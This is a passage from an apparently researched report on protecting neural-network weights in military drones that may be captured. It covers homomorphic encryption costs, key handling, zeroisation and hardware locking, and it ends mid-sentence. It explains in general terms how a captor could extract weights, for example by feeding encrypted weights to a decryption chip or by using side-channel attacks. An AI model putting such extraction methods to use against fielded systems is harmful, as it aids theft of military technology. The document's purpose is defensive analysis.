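A toy version with small numbers shows the principle, though it would be easy to break. The owner picks a secret key, here 100,003, and encrypts a weight by adding a random multiple of 100 and a random multiple of the key. The sum is the ciphertext.

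| Weight | Multiple of 100 | Multiple of the key | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 400,012 | 400,314 |
| 7 | 100 | 600,018 | 600,125 |

To decrypt a ciphertext, the owner divides it by the key and reads the last two digits of the remainder. For 400,314 the remainder is 302, so the weight is 2.

A neuron with these weights and the inputs 3 and 5 should produce 3×2 + 5×7 = 41. A computer that has only the ciphertexts can calculate

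3 × 400,314 + 5 × 600,125 = 4,201,567

Dividing this by the key leaves a remainder of 1,441, whose last two digits are 41. The computer has done the neuron's sum without access to the key or either unencrypted weight.

The random multiples of 100 are called noise. Without noise, an attacker who guessed a few of the encrypted numbers could easily work out the key. But the noise grows during a calculation, from 300 and 100 in the two weights to 1,400 in the sum. Multiplying two ciphertexts makes it grow much faster. If the computer now squares its result, the remainder should be 1,441² = 2,076,481, which is larger than the key. Dividing by the key therefore leaves a remainder of 76,421, and the owner reads 21 instead of the correct answer, 81, the last two digits of 41² = 1,681.

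Gentry's remedy was bootstrapping, which reduces the noise before it gets too large. The owner gives the computer an encrypted copy of the key. The computer uses it to decrypt the ciphertext homomorphically, which puts the number in a new ciphertext without ever revealing it. The new ciphertext has only the noise that bootstrapping itself adds. The computer can repeat this indefinitely, but bootstrapping is the slowest operation in FHE.

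### Large ciphertexts and approximate functions

Most recent work on encrypted neural networks uses a scheme called CKKS, which handles decimal numbers with small errors. Ebel, Garimella and Reagen (2023), in *Orion*, describe software that converts ordinary neural networks to run under CKKS. A ciphertext in this scheme is a pair of polynomials, each stored as a long list of very large whole numbers. With 65,536 numbers of 1,500 bits in each list, one ciphertext takes up

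2 × 65,536 × 1,500 ÷ 8 ≈ 25 million bytes

The ciphertext can hold 32,768 ordinary numbers, which would take up 131 kilobytes unencrypted. Even when full, it is about 190 times as large as the unencrypted numbers.

CKKS allows a limited number of multiplications in a row, which cryptographers call levels. In *Orion*, bootstrapping leaves ten levels for the network to use. A neuron's weighted sum takes only one, but the function that follows it can take many more. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, requires checking whether a number is negative, and a computer cannot do that directly on a ciphertext. It has to approximate ReLU with a polynomial, because a polynomial needs only addition and multiplication.

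Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peregrine*, use a short polynomial. Written out and rounded, it is

ReLU(x) ≈ 0.150 + 0.500x + 0.299x² − 0.0166x⁴

| x | −3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Polynomial | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.08 | 3.00 | −131 |

The polynomial works well between −3 and 3 but fails badly outside that range. Ling and colleagues therefore rescale its inputs and briefly retrain the network to adapt it to the approximation. The accuracy of the smallest detector they tested fell from 0.280 to 0.257 on a standard scale from 0 to 1.

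Ebel and colleagues used a more exact version of ReLU that takes 14 levels, more than bootstrapping restores. With it, ResNet-20, a small image classifier that researchers often use as a benchmark, needed 37 bootstraps and 618 seconds per picture. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smoother function whose approximation takes seven levels, reduced this to 19 bootstraps and 301 seconds.

### The cost of one neuron

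*NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each CKKS operation took on an Ascend 910B4, a data-centre chip built for neural networks. These timings show how long it would take to compute a neuron with two encrypted weights and two encrypted inputs.

| Step | Operation on ciphertexts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the inputs by the weights | One multiplication | 4.6 ms |
| Add the two products | One rotation and one addition | 5.3 ms |
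| Calculate x² for the polynomial | One multiplication | 4.6 ms |
| Calculate x⁴ | One multiplication | 4.6 ms |
| Restore the levels, when they run out | One bootstrap | 950 ms |

The two products sit in different positions in the same ciphertext, so the computer has to rotate the ciphertext to line them up before it can add them. Without the bootstrap, the neuron takes about 19 milliseconds, while an ordinary processor does the unencrypted calculation in a few billionths of a second.

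The comparison is somewhat unfair to FHE, because each operation acts on all 32,768 numbers in a ciphertext at once. In the same 19 milliseconds, the chip could calculate about 16,000 of these neurons. Most of the effort in encrypted inference goes into arranging the data so that few positions in each ciphertext are empty. Even with every position filled, a multiplication takes about 140 nanoseconds per number, and a modern graphics processor can do millions of ordinary multiplications in that time.

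### Measured times against a camera

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. The last column of the table shows the encrypted inference time divided by this limit.

| Source | Network | Picture size in pixels | Hardware | Time | Multiple of 33 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebel and colleagues | YOLO-v1, a detector with 139 million weights | 448 × 448 | One processor thread | 17.5 hours | 1.9 million |
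| Ebel and colleagues | ResNet-50, a classifier with 26 million weights | 224 × 224 | One processor thread | 9 hours | 970,000 |
| Ling and colleagues | YOLOv5n, a detector with 1.9 million weights | 512 × 512 | One processor thread | 2.5 hours | 267,000 |
| Ke and colleagues | ResNet-20, a classifier with about 270,000 weights | 32 × 32 | Ascend 910B4 | 9.87 seconds | 296 |
| Ke and colleagues | Digit classifier with 118,000 weights | 28 × 28 | Ascend 910B4 | 0.16 seconds for eight pictures | 5 |

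YOLOv5n is closest to what a drone might carry, since it is smaller than the racing drone's gate detector. The encrypted inference time that Ling and colleagues report excludes the last part of the network, which draws the boxes. Even without that part, the drone would run out of power before it had analysed one picture.

This figure overstates the gap because it is for a single processor thread, which is slow. The Ascend chip ran ResNet-20 about 82 times as fast as one processor core. If it sped up YOLOv5n by as much, each picture would take about 108 seconds, which is still about 3,200 times too long. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel more than two kilometres in that time.

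Ke and colleagues report that the digit classifier takes 19.81 milliseconds per picture, but this is an average over eight pictures in one ciphertext, and the first answer arrives only when all eight are finished. A drone would first have to wait about a quarter of a second for its camera to take eight pictures. The network also recognises only handwritten digits and is shallow enough to need no bootstrapping.

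A control policy is smaller still, but it has to react faster. The Delft racing drone's policy has two milliseconds for each set of motor commands. It would need at least seven multiplications in a row, four for its sets of weights and three for the squaring functions between them. The fastest graphics-card system in Ke and colleagues' comparison takes 0.32 milliseconds per multiplication at a small setting, or about 2.3 milliseconds for seven. The later multiplications would be a little faster, because ciphertexts shrink as they use up levels. But each layer also needs rotations, which take about as long as multiplications, so the policy would miss its deadline even on a data-centre graphics card.

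Inference on encrypted data has improved a great deal. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) traces the field back to CryptoNets, which in 2016 classified encrypted handwritten digits by replacing the usual activation functions with squaring. By 2024, a system called HyPHEN could run ResNet-18, a classifier for full-sized photographs, in tens of seconds on one graphics card, which is still at least 300 times too slow to keep up with a camera.

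### Dedicated chips

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on faster hardware for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) through a programme called DPRIVE, whose best known result is Intel's Heracles chip. Privacy Guides' *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) reports that Heracles ran seven key FHE operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times as fast as an Intel server processor.

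Those ratios would cut the 2.5 hours for Ling and colleagues' detector to between 1.6 and 8.3 seconds if they applied directly, which is still 48 to 250 times too slow. The real gain would probably be smaller. Ke and colleagues ran bootstrapping 310 times as fast on the Ascend chip as on one processor core, but ResNet-20 only 82 times as fast, because a whole network also has to move data and do work that the chip speeds up less.

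Intel demonstrated Heracles by checking an encrypted vote in 14 microseconds, a much simpler task than finding a truck in a picture. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes Heracles as a scalable proof of concept that is not yet useful.

Heracles is also a poor fit for a small drone. According to All About Industries, it draws about 176 watts and comes as a liquid-cooled server card. Jetson Orin modules draw between about 7 and 60 watts, depending on the model. Heracles would use about 29 watt-hours in ten minutes, more than the standard battery of a DJI Mini 4 Pro holds. A large military drone, a ship or a truck could supply the power and carry the weight, but the chip would still be too slow to process a camera feed.

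Memory is another obstacle. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra keys that FHE needs for its calculations at 10 to 50 gigabytes for a typical neural network. The encoded weights can take up much more, reaching hundreds of gigabytes even for MobileNet, which Google designed for phones. Jetson Orin modules have between 4 and 64 gigabytes of memory.

*Cerium* reduces the memory that large models need more than a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in how CKKS encodes unencrypted weights. This would probably not work for encrypted weights, because ciphertexts look random and so lack such regularities.

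### Who says it is too slow

Few public judgements about FHE's speed concern combat. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet mature enough for the scale and performance that AI inference requires, but they were discussing large models in data centres. Ebel and colleagues called their own detector, which took 17.5 hours to run, "far from practical". Mobility Engineering's *Development of a Secure Private Neural Network Capability*, an article about sensitive databases, describes traditional ways of doing arithmetic on encrypted data as "intractably slow". The broadest estimate, from IEEE Spectrum and quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, is that FHE can take thousands or even tens of thousands of times as long as ordinary computing.

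The example closest to battlefield use comes from Resilience Media, which describes Duality, a company that wants to use homomorphic encryption to protect sensitive data in tactical analysis by AI. It calls the technology promising but "not fully functional". An analyst can wait a minute for a language model to answer a question about intelligence reports, but a drone steering towards a moving vehicle can't wait that long. If FHE is not ready for tactical analysis, it is even further from being ready for drones.

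The conclusion that FHE is too slow for combat therefore rests mainly on the measured times. These strongly support it for a vehicle that steers by camera, but they do not rule out FHE for a parked sensor that classifies one small image a minute and has enough power and memory.

### The case for faster FHE

Ganji accepts that FHE requires a lot of computation but disagrees that this makes it impractical. She argues that it scales, and advises her audience to "reconsider talking to" anyone who says otherwise. Shin and Stehlé (2024), in *Practical performance of CKKS and encrypted training and inference for classification*, add that FHE gives attackers fewer openings than TEEs do, although people sometimes dismiss it as too heavy. They work for CryptoLab, which develops FHE software.

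The best recent results give this view some support. *Cerium* was the first system on graphics processors to bootstrap a CKKS ciphertext in under ten milliseconds, taking 7.5. At that speed, the 19 bootstraps in ResNet-20 would take

19 × 7.5 ms ≈ 143 ms

This is about four times the limit for a camera, not 300 times. The true time would be longer, because this estimate leaves out the rest of the network and assumes that every bootstrap is as fast as the best one.

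Specialised chips could be faster still. Jayashankar and colleagues report that Cinnamon, a proposed system of several FHE chips, is up to 4.4 times as fast as *Cerium*. If bootstrapping sped up by the same factor, ResNet-20's bootstraps would take about 32 milliseconds, just within the limit. But Jayashankar and colleagues consider such chips impractical to produce widely for now, because they need the most advanced manufacturing. The 32-millisecond estimate is also for an image of only 32 × 32 pixels, and YOLOv5n was given one with 256 times as many.

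Smaller networks would help too. Some researchers propose flying a drone with a network that works on encrypted camera images. They reduce the computation through distillation, which means training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". An army could also use distillation when the weights are encrypted, though the network would lose some accuracy.

*Secure and Efficient UAV-Based Face Detection via Homomorphic Encryption and Edge Computing* (Nguyen, Bui et al., 2025) describes a similar system for recognising faces from a drone. The drone finds faces with an ordinary detector, shrinks each one to 28 × 28 pixels, encrypts it, and sends it to a nearby server. The server runs a three-layer network on the encrypted face and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt. The network identified the right person among 11 about 95% of the time, almost as often as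 without encryption.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system only in simulation and left tests on real hardware for later. Their design also keeps FHE's heavy calculations off the drone. The detector that runs on the drone is unencrypted, so a captor could copy it.

### Existing systems encrypt the picture and not the weights

The systems from teams led by Nguyen, Ebel, Ke and Jayashankar protect the input but leave the weights unencrypted. This makes sense for a company that offers a model over the internet, because the customer wants to hide a medical scan or a face from the company, which already has the weights. A captured drone has the opposite problem, because its owner needs to hide the weights from a captor who can choose the input images.

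FHE can encrypt the weights instead, but the calculation becomes harder. The picture can stay unencrypted, so the first layer multiplies encrypted weights by ordinary numbers. But its results are encrypted, so from the second layer onwards the computer has to multiply one ciphertext by another. Ebel and colleagues explain that this needs an extra, slow step, which multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number does not. Inference on a vehicle that encrypts its weights is therefore likely to take longer than the published times.

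Leaving the weights unencrypted would also expose them to side-channel attacks again. Ganji warns that someone who monitors a chip's physical signals may be able to extract a model's weights even when the user's data is encrypted.

### The key to the output also opens the weights

Even if a future chip could run an encrypted detector in a few milliseconds, the result would still be a ciphertext. In the toy example, the computer outputs 4,201,567, which a motor can't use. The vehicle needs the key, 100,003, to decrypt that number to 41. A captor who finds the key can also decrypt 400,314 to recover the weight 2.

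Real FHE schemes have the same problem, because a calculation can combine only ciphertexts that share a key. The output is therefore encrypted under the same key as the weights. FHE schemes can convert a ciphertext from one key to another, but converting the output to a second key and storing only that key on board would not protect the weights. The vehicle would also need the conversion data, which a captor could use to convert the encrypted weights and then decrypt them with the second key.

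If the decryption key is on board, the owner has the same problem as with an encrypted disk. If the key stays at the base, the vehicle has to send every encrypted result there and wait for the answer. A vehicle with a good enough link to do that could send its pictures to the base instead, where an ordinary computer could run the unencrypted model thousands of times faster.

Homomorphic encryption usually divides the work between two parties. In *Cerium*, a user holds the key and a server does the calculation, so the server never needs to read the answer. An autonomous vehicle has to hold the key and do the calculation itself, so anyone who captures the vehicle also gets the key.

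### A chip that decrypts only outputs

An owner could keep the key in a small tamper-resistant chip that decrypts only motor commands. The large, exposed processor would then handle only ciphertexts, and the captor would have to attack the chip.

It is hard to make the chip decrypt only motor commands, because an encrypted weight looks just like an encrypted command. The captor can therefore send encrypted weights to the chip and read the output. If the chip returned four numbers 500 times a second, as the Delft policy does, the captor could read all 10,180 of that policy's weights in about five seconds. The gate detector's 3.2 million weights would take about 27 minutes.

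A list of forbidden ciphertexts would not stop this. In the toy example, the captor can add 5 to the encrypted weight 400,314 and send the chip 400,319 instead. The chip returns 7, and the captor subtracts 5 to get the weight, 2.

The chip would therefore need proof that each ciphertext came from running the whole network on a picture. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that FHE does not provide this proof. Ganji's team is developing a way for a computer to prove that it has run an AI model correctly, and a similar method might work here. But producing a proof usually takes much longer than the calculation itself, and the vehicle would need a new one for every picture.

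CKKS has a further weakness that Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described in 2021. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials, c₀ and c₁, and decrypting it with the secret key s means calculating

result = c₀ + c₁ · s

The captor already has c₀ and c₁. If the chip returns the full, unrounded result, s is the only unknown, and the captor can solve for it. The chip can prevent this by adding random noise to its answers, which makes them slightly less accurate.

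Even if all of this worked, the key would be only as safe as the chip. An owner who trusts a chip to protect the key could consider running the model inside it unencrypted, which would be much faster. FHE makes sense only for models too large for the protected chip, which are also the models it runs most slowly.

### Functional encryption

In functional encryption, a key reveals only the result of one particular calculation on the encrypted data. This seems to be what a drone needs, since it could obtain the motor commands without being able to decrypt the weights.

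Practical schemes exist for sums of products, which neurons calculate. In the toy example, the owner would encrypt the weights 2 and 7 and make a key for the inputs 3 and 5. Anyone with that key could calculate 41 but could not decrypt the individual weights.

A drone constantly sees new inputs, and each set needs its own key. Making these keys requires a master key, which would have to be on board. A captor could use it to make a key for the inputs 1 and 0, which gives the first weight, 2, and then a key for 0 and 1, which gives the second, 7. More computing power would not prevent this, because the answers contain the weights.

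Hiding the weights would require a scheme that computes the whole network in one step, reveals only the final output, and accepts any new image without a master key. Such schemes exist in theory, but they depend on methods closely related to program obfuscation and are far from practical.

### Program obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can learn anything useful from its code. An obfuscated drone controller would contain the weights and everything needed to use them, accept ordinary pictures, and return ordinary commands. It would not need a separate key or a special chip.

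In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this ideal for every program. Later research has concentrated on a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build it from well-studied assumptions, but their construction was theoretical and much too slow for a neural network.

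Under this weaker guarantee, the captor could still learn anything that can be worked out from the outputs. The exact weights would be hidden only to the extent that other networks of the same size give the same outputs for every input.

Obfuscation would also not stop the captor from using the model. The controller would be an ordinary file that runs on any computer, so the captor could install it in its own drones or run many copies at once. Both would be much harder if the controller needed a key locked in a chip.

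### The November 2026 lattice attack

The security of CKKS depends on a problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees many pairs a and b that satisfy

b = a · s + e

where s is the secret key and e is a small random error that changes each time. Without the errors, anyone could find s with school algebra. With them, the problem becomes extremely hard at large sizes. Cryptographers study it as a question about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. CKKS uses a version in which a, b, s and e are polynomials, because this structure is what lets one operation act on thousands of numbers.

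On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack's advantage grows with n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial. For a fixed number of polynomials, the running time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n.

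In a simplified version without the hidden constants, the attack would take 2²²⁵ steps for n = 32,768 (2¹⁵) and 2²⁵⁶ steps for n = 65,536 (2¹⁶). Doubling n raises the exponent from 225 to 256, whereas cryptographers had expected it to roughly double. The real attack would take far more steps. For the smallest version of ML-KEM, a US encryption standard, CIRG estimates far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

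CIRG recommends continuing to adopt the US standards, but does not discuss FHE, which may be more exposed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related standard for signatures, keep n at 256 and gain security by using more polynomials. CKKS instead uses very few polynomials, with n between 16,384 and 131,072, and they have the type of structure that the attack exploits. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards are unaffected because the attack requires an extremely large n, but this is less reassuring for FHE.

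The attack does not necessarily break CKKS. CIRG says the attack covers only "some versions" of learning with errors, and Ryan notes that other settings, such as the size of the numbers and the errors, strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. CKKS differs from the standards in these settings too. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai (2026), writes that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether researchers can make the attack work better with more polynomials. CKKS uses so few polynomials that this limit would give it little protection.

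The danger to a captured drone is distant because the attack needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, but they are only slightly faster than earlier ones in theory. A captor could store the encrypted weights until a suitable quantum computer existed, but by then the drone's model would probably be worth little.

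The attack may still make FHE slower. If designers need a larger n to keep the same security, every operation takes longer. *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* (2026) reports that doubling n from 8,192 to 16,384 doubled the time in tests on encrypted image classification, from 1.31 to 2.62 seconds. Designers could instead use lattices without the special structure, which Anthropic's other results suggest are secure. But they could then no longer process thousands of numbers in one operation, and FHE would lose most of the speed it has gained.

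## Designing vehicles on the assumption that some will be captured

Encryption, TPMs and protected processors are meant to stop a captor from reading what the vehicle carries. A designer can instead keep the model at the base, ensure that the decryption key is gone before a captor reaches the vehicle, or arrange the fleet so that one leaked model does limited harm. Many of these measures cost less than stronger encryption or hardware protection, but they can make the vehicle less useful when its link or power fails.

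### Running the model at the base

A vehicle with a reliable link can send camera images to a detection model on a computer at the base and receive commands in return. Anyone who captures the vehicle then gets a camera, a radio and some flight software, but not the model. The captor might still pose as the vehicle and query the model over the link until the owner notices and cuts that vehicle off.

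Some networks have to stay on board. Compressing, sending and decoding a video image usually takes tens of milliseconds, far longer than the Delft policy's two-millisecond deadline. A detector can tolerate more delay. If each result takes 200 milliseconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves four metres before receiving it, which matters little during a search but a lot in the last second before the drone reaches a moving truck.

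The main drawback is that the drone loses its detector when the enemy jams the link, often close to the target. American buyers want drones that depend less on the link. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) is the tender for the second phase of a $1.1 billion Pentagon programme to buy cheap attack drones. It requires the drones to withstand jamming and lists onboard logic that continues the mission after the command link fails as a desirable feature.

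A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone avoids radio jamming, and a computer at the other end could run the detector. But the drone has to carry the spool, and a broken cable has the same effect as a jammed radio. The tender accepts such drones and asks their makers to supply some with at least 20 kilometres of fibre. The organisers test these drones with and without the fibre.

### Carrying only what one mission needs

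A drone sent to attack trucks on one road does not need to recognise radars or navigate over the next province. If it carries only a truck detector and terrain images for that road, a captor learns much less about the army's other plans. A smaller network also fits more easily into a trusted execution environment (TEE), where memory is scarce.

Some information doesn't need to be on the vehicle. Ukrainian officials could read the Molniya's target types in its code. A detector identifies each class by a number, and the rest of the software can use that number without a name such as "propane tank". If the makers keep the list of names at the base, a captor has to work out the classes by running pictures through the model.

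A narrow model makes the drone less adaptable. A drone that can recognize only trucks cannot look for boats if the trucks have gone, and the launch crew has to load the right files before every flight. A narrow model may also reveal more about the drone's mission, since terrain images of a single road show where the drone was going.

### Loading the key at launch

Just before launch, an operator can load the decryption key over a cable into working memory, which loses its contents without power. The drone's storage then holds only the encrypted model. The software decrypts the weights into working memory and can immediately overwrite its copy of the key, but the unencrypted weights stay in memory for the rest of the flight.

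Suppose such a drone hits a wall in enemy territory, its battery tears loose, and soldiers find it an hour later. The weights have almost certainly faded from memory by then, even in winter. The captor has an encrypted file but no key. Repairing the board or breaking secure boot or the TPM does not help, because the key is no longer in the vehicle. The captor can still identify the computer and the camera, and read any software that the maker left unencrypted.

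The other drone flies into a net and stays switched on. The captor now has a running computer with the weights in memory and can connect another power supply before the battery runs out. The captor can then query the model, record the processor's emissions, or look for a software flaw that exposes the weights.

However, the captor has to avoid interrupting the power. The voltage attacks on Tesla's and AMD's chips restart the processor repeatedly, and this drone cannot load its model again after a restart, so the captor would have to read what remained in memory within seconds or chill the chips first. Kühnapfel and colleagues also had to remove parts from Tesla's board before their attack, which is hard to do on a running computer. A captor can practise on other drones, but gets only one attempt on each running drone.

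| State of the drone | Key stored on board | Key loaded at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed and lost power, but repairable | A model that loads again after repair, with unlimited restarts | An encrypted file without its key |
| Landed intact with its battery connected | A working model, with unlimited restarts | A working model until the first loss of power |

A capacitor that kept the key in memory for ten seconds after a power loss would let the drone reload its model after most brief power failures in flight, and the key would still be lost after a crash. For this to work, the software would have to avoid overwriting its copy of the key. Launch crews also need a device that holds the keys, and the enemy may capture that too, so it should hold keys only for the drones about to fly.

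### Erasing the key on purpose

Zeroisation means erasing keys or data when a vehicle detects tampering or loss. Erasing a 32-byte key is faster and more reliable than erasing a model. Flash storage spreads wear by writing new data to different cells, so a command to overwrite a file can leave the old copy in place. If the model is encrypted, erasing every copy of the key makes all copies of the file useless. The vehicle also has to clear the unencrypted weights from working memory.

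An operator can order the erasure by radio, but a captor can block the order by jamming the vehicle or putting it in a metal box. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so they could not have received such an order.

General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Approved Data and Comms Protection for Unmanned Systems*, a page advertising military encryption equipment, lists a "Heartbeat Signal Zeroize" feature. The name suggests that the equipment erases its keys when a regular signal stops. If so, putting the vehicle in a metal box would trigger the erasure by blocking the signal. Jamming would also trigger it, so an enemy could disable every such drone in an area by jamming the signal for long enough.

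An onboard timer can erase the drone's key and weights without a communications link. If a mission lasts at most 20 minutes, the timer could go off 25 minutes after launch. Someone who nets the drone ten minutes into its flight would then have 15 minutes to extract the model. That is far too short for the published side-channel attacks, but it may be enough for a captor who already knows of a software flaw and has a tool ready to exploit it. The timer also has to run somewhere the captor cannot stop it.

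Tamper sensors can detect light inside a sealed case, a cut in a fine wire mesh, or an abnormal voltage or temperature. They need power to respond, so a module that must protect a key after a crash usually needs its own small battery. The US Navy SBIR call for research proposals *Secure Data Module for Leave-Behind Applications* asks for an encrypted, tamper-protected storage module for equipment that troops leave behind. The module should run from a battery pack, work without ventilation, and be smaller and lighter than existing products. Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon TPM showed that sensors do not stop every attacker.

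Accidental erasure is the main risk. S2MARTS planned orders for 60,000 drones in the programme's second phase. If the sensors on one in a thousand wrongly erased the model, 60 drones would reach the battlefield without it. An army could tolerate that, but a design fault could affect many drones at once. For example, a temperature limit set too close to normal winter conditions could disable a whole unit's drones on the first cold morning.

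Erasing a drone's control policy in flight could make it crash into people on its own side, and erasing a self-driving car's neural networks on a motorway would endanger everyone nearby. The vehicle should therefore wait until it has stopped before erasing its networks, or erase only those it can safely do without. Designers of civilian vehicles also need to preserve the records that investigators use after an accident.

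### Locking a model to one chip

Hardware locking makes a stolen model hard to run on other computers. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods. A "hard" lock changes the stored weights using a fingerprint measured from the chip, and the chip reverses the change when it runs the model.

In a toy version, the weights are 2 and 7, and the chip's fingerprint gives the numbers 31 and 58. The owner adds these to the weights and stores the sums, 33 and 65. The right chip subtracts 31 and 58 to recover the weights, and for inputs 3 and 5 it gets the correct answer, 2×3 + 7×5 = 41. Another chip, whose fingerprint gives 12 and 90, recovers 21 and −25 and gets −62 for the same inputs.

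One possible fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and chips of the same design can share it. NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 8000 cards, for example, gave the same result. A lock based on this fingerprint would not stop a captor who can buy the same Jetson module from a reseller.

On-chip SRAM provides a stronger fingerprint. When the chip powers on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, partly because of tiny manufacturing variations, and every chip has a different pattern. Clifford and colleagues consider it infeasible to break a lock based on this pattern without the original chip.

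A "soft" lock lets the model run elsewhere, but slowly or badly. One version uses pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero so that suitable chips can skip them. The owner trains the network to minimise

error(p₁) + λ × (ε − error(p₂))²

where p₁ is the share of weights removed in the owner's version, p₂ is the share removed in a version for other hardware, and ε is the high error the owner wants that version to have. The number λ sets how much the second part matters. Undoing the lock costs about as much as fine-tuning the model, which an army with its own training pictures could probably afford.

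Clifford and colleagues suggest that carmakers could use locks to distribute new models with less risk of theft. A lock tied to one chip would also stop a captor from using the stored file in its own drones or running it in thousands of simulations on servers. But the researchers assume that the attacker lacks the authorised hardware, which a captor often has. The captor can study the model's behaviour on the original chip, and if the unlocked weights reach working memory, anyone who copies them from there can run them anywhere. The lock helps most when a crash destroys the chip but not the storage, or when an intruder copies only the file.

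### Giving each vehicle its own key and model

An owner can compute each vehicle's key from its serial number and a master key that stays at the base. But separate keys add little protection if every vehicle carries the same model.

Different models would limit the damage more. Suppose a fleet used five equally common trackers and the captor had one of them. With the scores from Xie and colleagues' umbrella tests, 53.6% on the captured tracker and 4.0% on the others, progressive patterns would average

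(1 × 53.6% + 4 × 4.0%) ÷ 5 ≈ 13.9%

The simpler patterns, which work better on unfamiliar trackers, would average about 17.3%. Even so, the fleet would be much less vulnerable than one with a single tracker. The benefit would probably be smaller if the five models had the same architecture and training data.

The protection also wears off as the enemy captures more drones. If each captured drone is equally likely to carry any of the five models, the captor needs on average

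5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 11

drones to obtain them all. The owner, meanwhile, has to train, test and maintain five models instead of one. The extra models also hide nothing about the army's targets if every drone carries the same target list.

Fast retraining makes a leaked model outdated sooner. The US defence secretary's 2025 memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* calls for software updates within hours and "nightly model retraining". The purpose is to keep up with changes on the battlefield, but the same system could replace leaked models. New models still have to reach the drones. Under Army guidance issued in January 2026, drones that commanders buy themselves are not allowed to connect to military networks without authorisation, so some units may have to carry updates by hand.

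### American rules and their exemptions

The Pentagon's basic rule on protecting captured technology, the directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), applies to systems containing "critical program information", including those bought for urgent needs. It calls for "cost-effective, risk-based protections", with anti-tamper measures only "when warranted", so it does not require them on every drone. The level of protection depends on how much harm a compromise would do and how exposed the system is likely to be.

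A drone that flies over enemy territory is about as exposed as equipment can be, so the decision to add anti-tamper protection depends mainly on how much harm a leak would cause. According to slides from OUSD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, anti-tamper should protect capabilities that contribute to American forces' "technical advantage". A detector trained on secret imagery could qualify, but a public model with minor changes probably would not.

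Separate rules cover stored data. STIG Viewer's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), an entry from a US military security checklist, requires at least commercial encryption for unclassified data on mobile computing devices and removable storage, unless the Pentagon has approved the data for public release. A drone's computer could reasonably count as a mobile computing device, though a commander might disagree.

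Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned systems vulnerable to the enemy* advises designers to encrypt stored data and plan for an attacker with physical access. It refers them to CNSSP-28, the US cybersecurity policy for unmanned national security systems, which requires encryption on all command links. A November 2025 White House memo also requires data encryption and secure software updates for federal agencies' drones, according to Carahsoft's *Ensuring Government Use of Secure Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025).

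Classified data needs stronger protection, which is hard to fit into a small drone. According to Navy SBIR, most encryption chips need NSA approval for each specific use, which makes them "extremely cost prohibitive". *Cybersecurity for unmanned systems* (Yen, Smigal and colleagues, 2017) also criticized long, costly approvals and strict limits on size and power. In a research proposal published by Inknowvation, the company Toyon said that an NSA-certified storage encryptor for unmanned systems, released in 2020, was too large and used too much power for small vehicles. An army may therefore have to keep classified models off its smallest drones.

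The United States has relaxed some rules for cheap drones. The 2025 memo states that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and orders the armed services to change or delete policies that overregulate them. The Department of the Army (2026) then exempted drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) from the usual cybersecurity authorisation, provided they stay off military networks and do not collect intelligence. The Army accepted that buying drones quickly and in large numbers would increase cybersecurity risk.

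Although this exempts commanders from an approval process, the same Army guidance makes them responsible for protecting whatever data their drones use, store or transmit. It does not specify encryption or any other method, so a commander could comply by using ordinary disk encryption, or could decide that a publicly available detector needs no protection.

The pass-or-fail conditions for the Drone Dominance qualifying event in June 2026 covered stable flight, a training munition, a command link and the origin of parts, but not encryption of stored data or resistance to tampering. Some of the programme's drones do get a security check. SpiderOak's *Blue UAS Recognized Assessor to deliver supply chain and cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced an Army contract to assess several of the makers.

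DSIAC's *What information is available on low cost tactical drone systems*, an inquiry from a Pentagon information centre, sought an $800 drone for attacking other drones and specified "Encryption: none". The inquiry does not make clear whether this refers to the radio link, the storage or both.

### What protection is worth on a $4,000 drone

The Drone Dominance tender fixes the price at $3,500 for a close-quarters drone and $4,500 for a long-range one, excluding the munition, so makers who add a $100 tamper-resistant module have to pay for it themselves. Adding the module would probably not win them a larger order either, because the published scoring covers performance in mock missions, soldiers' opinions, supply chain and production.

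For the buyer, protection is worthwhile if

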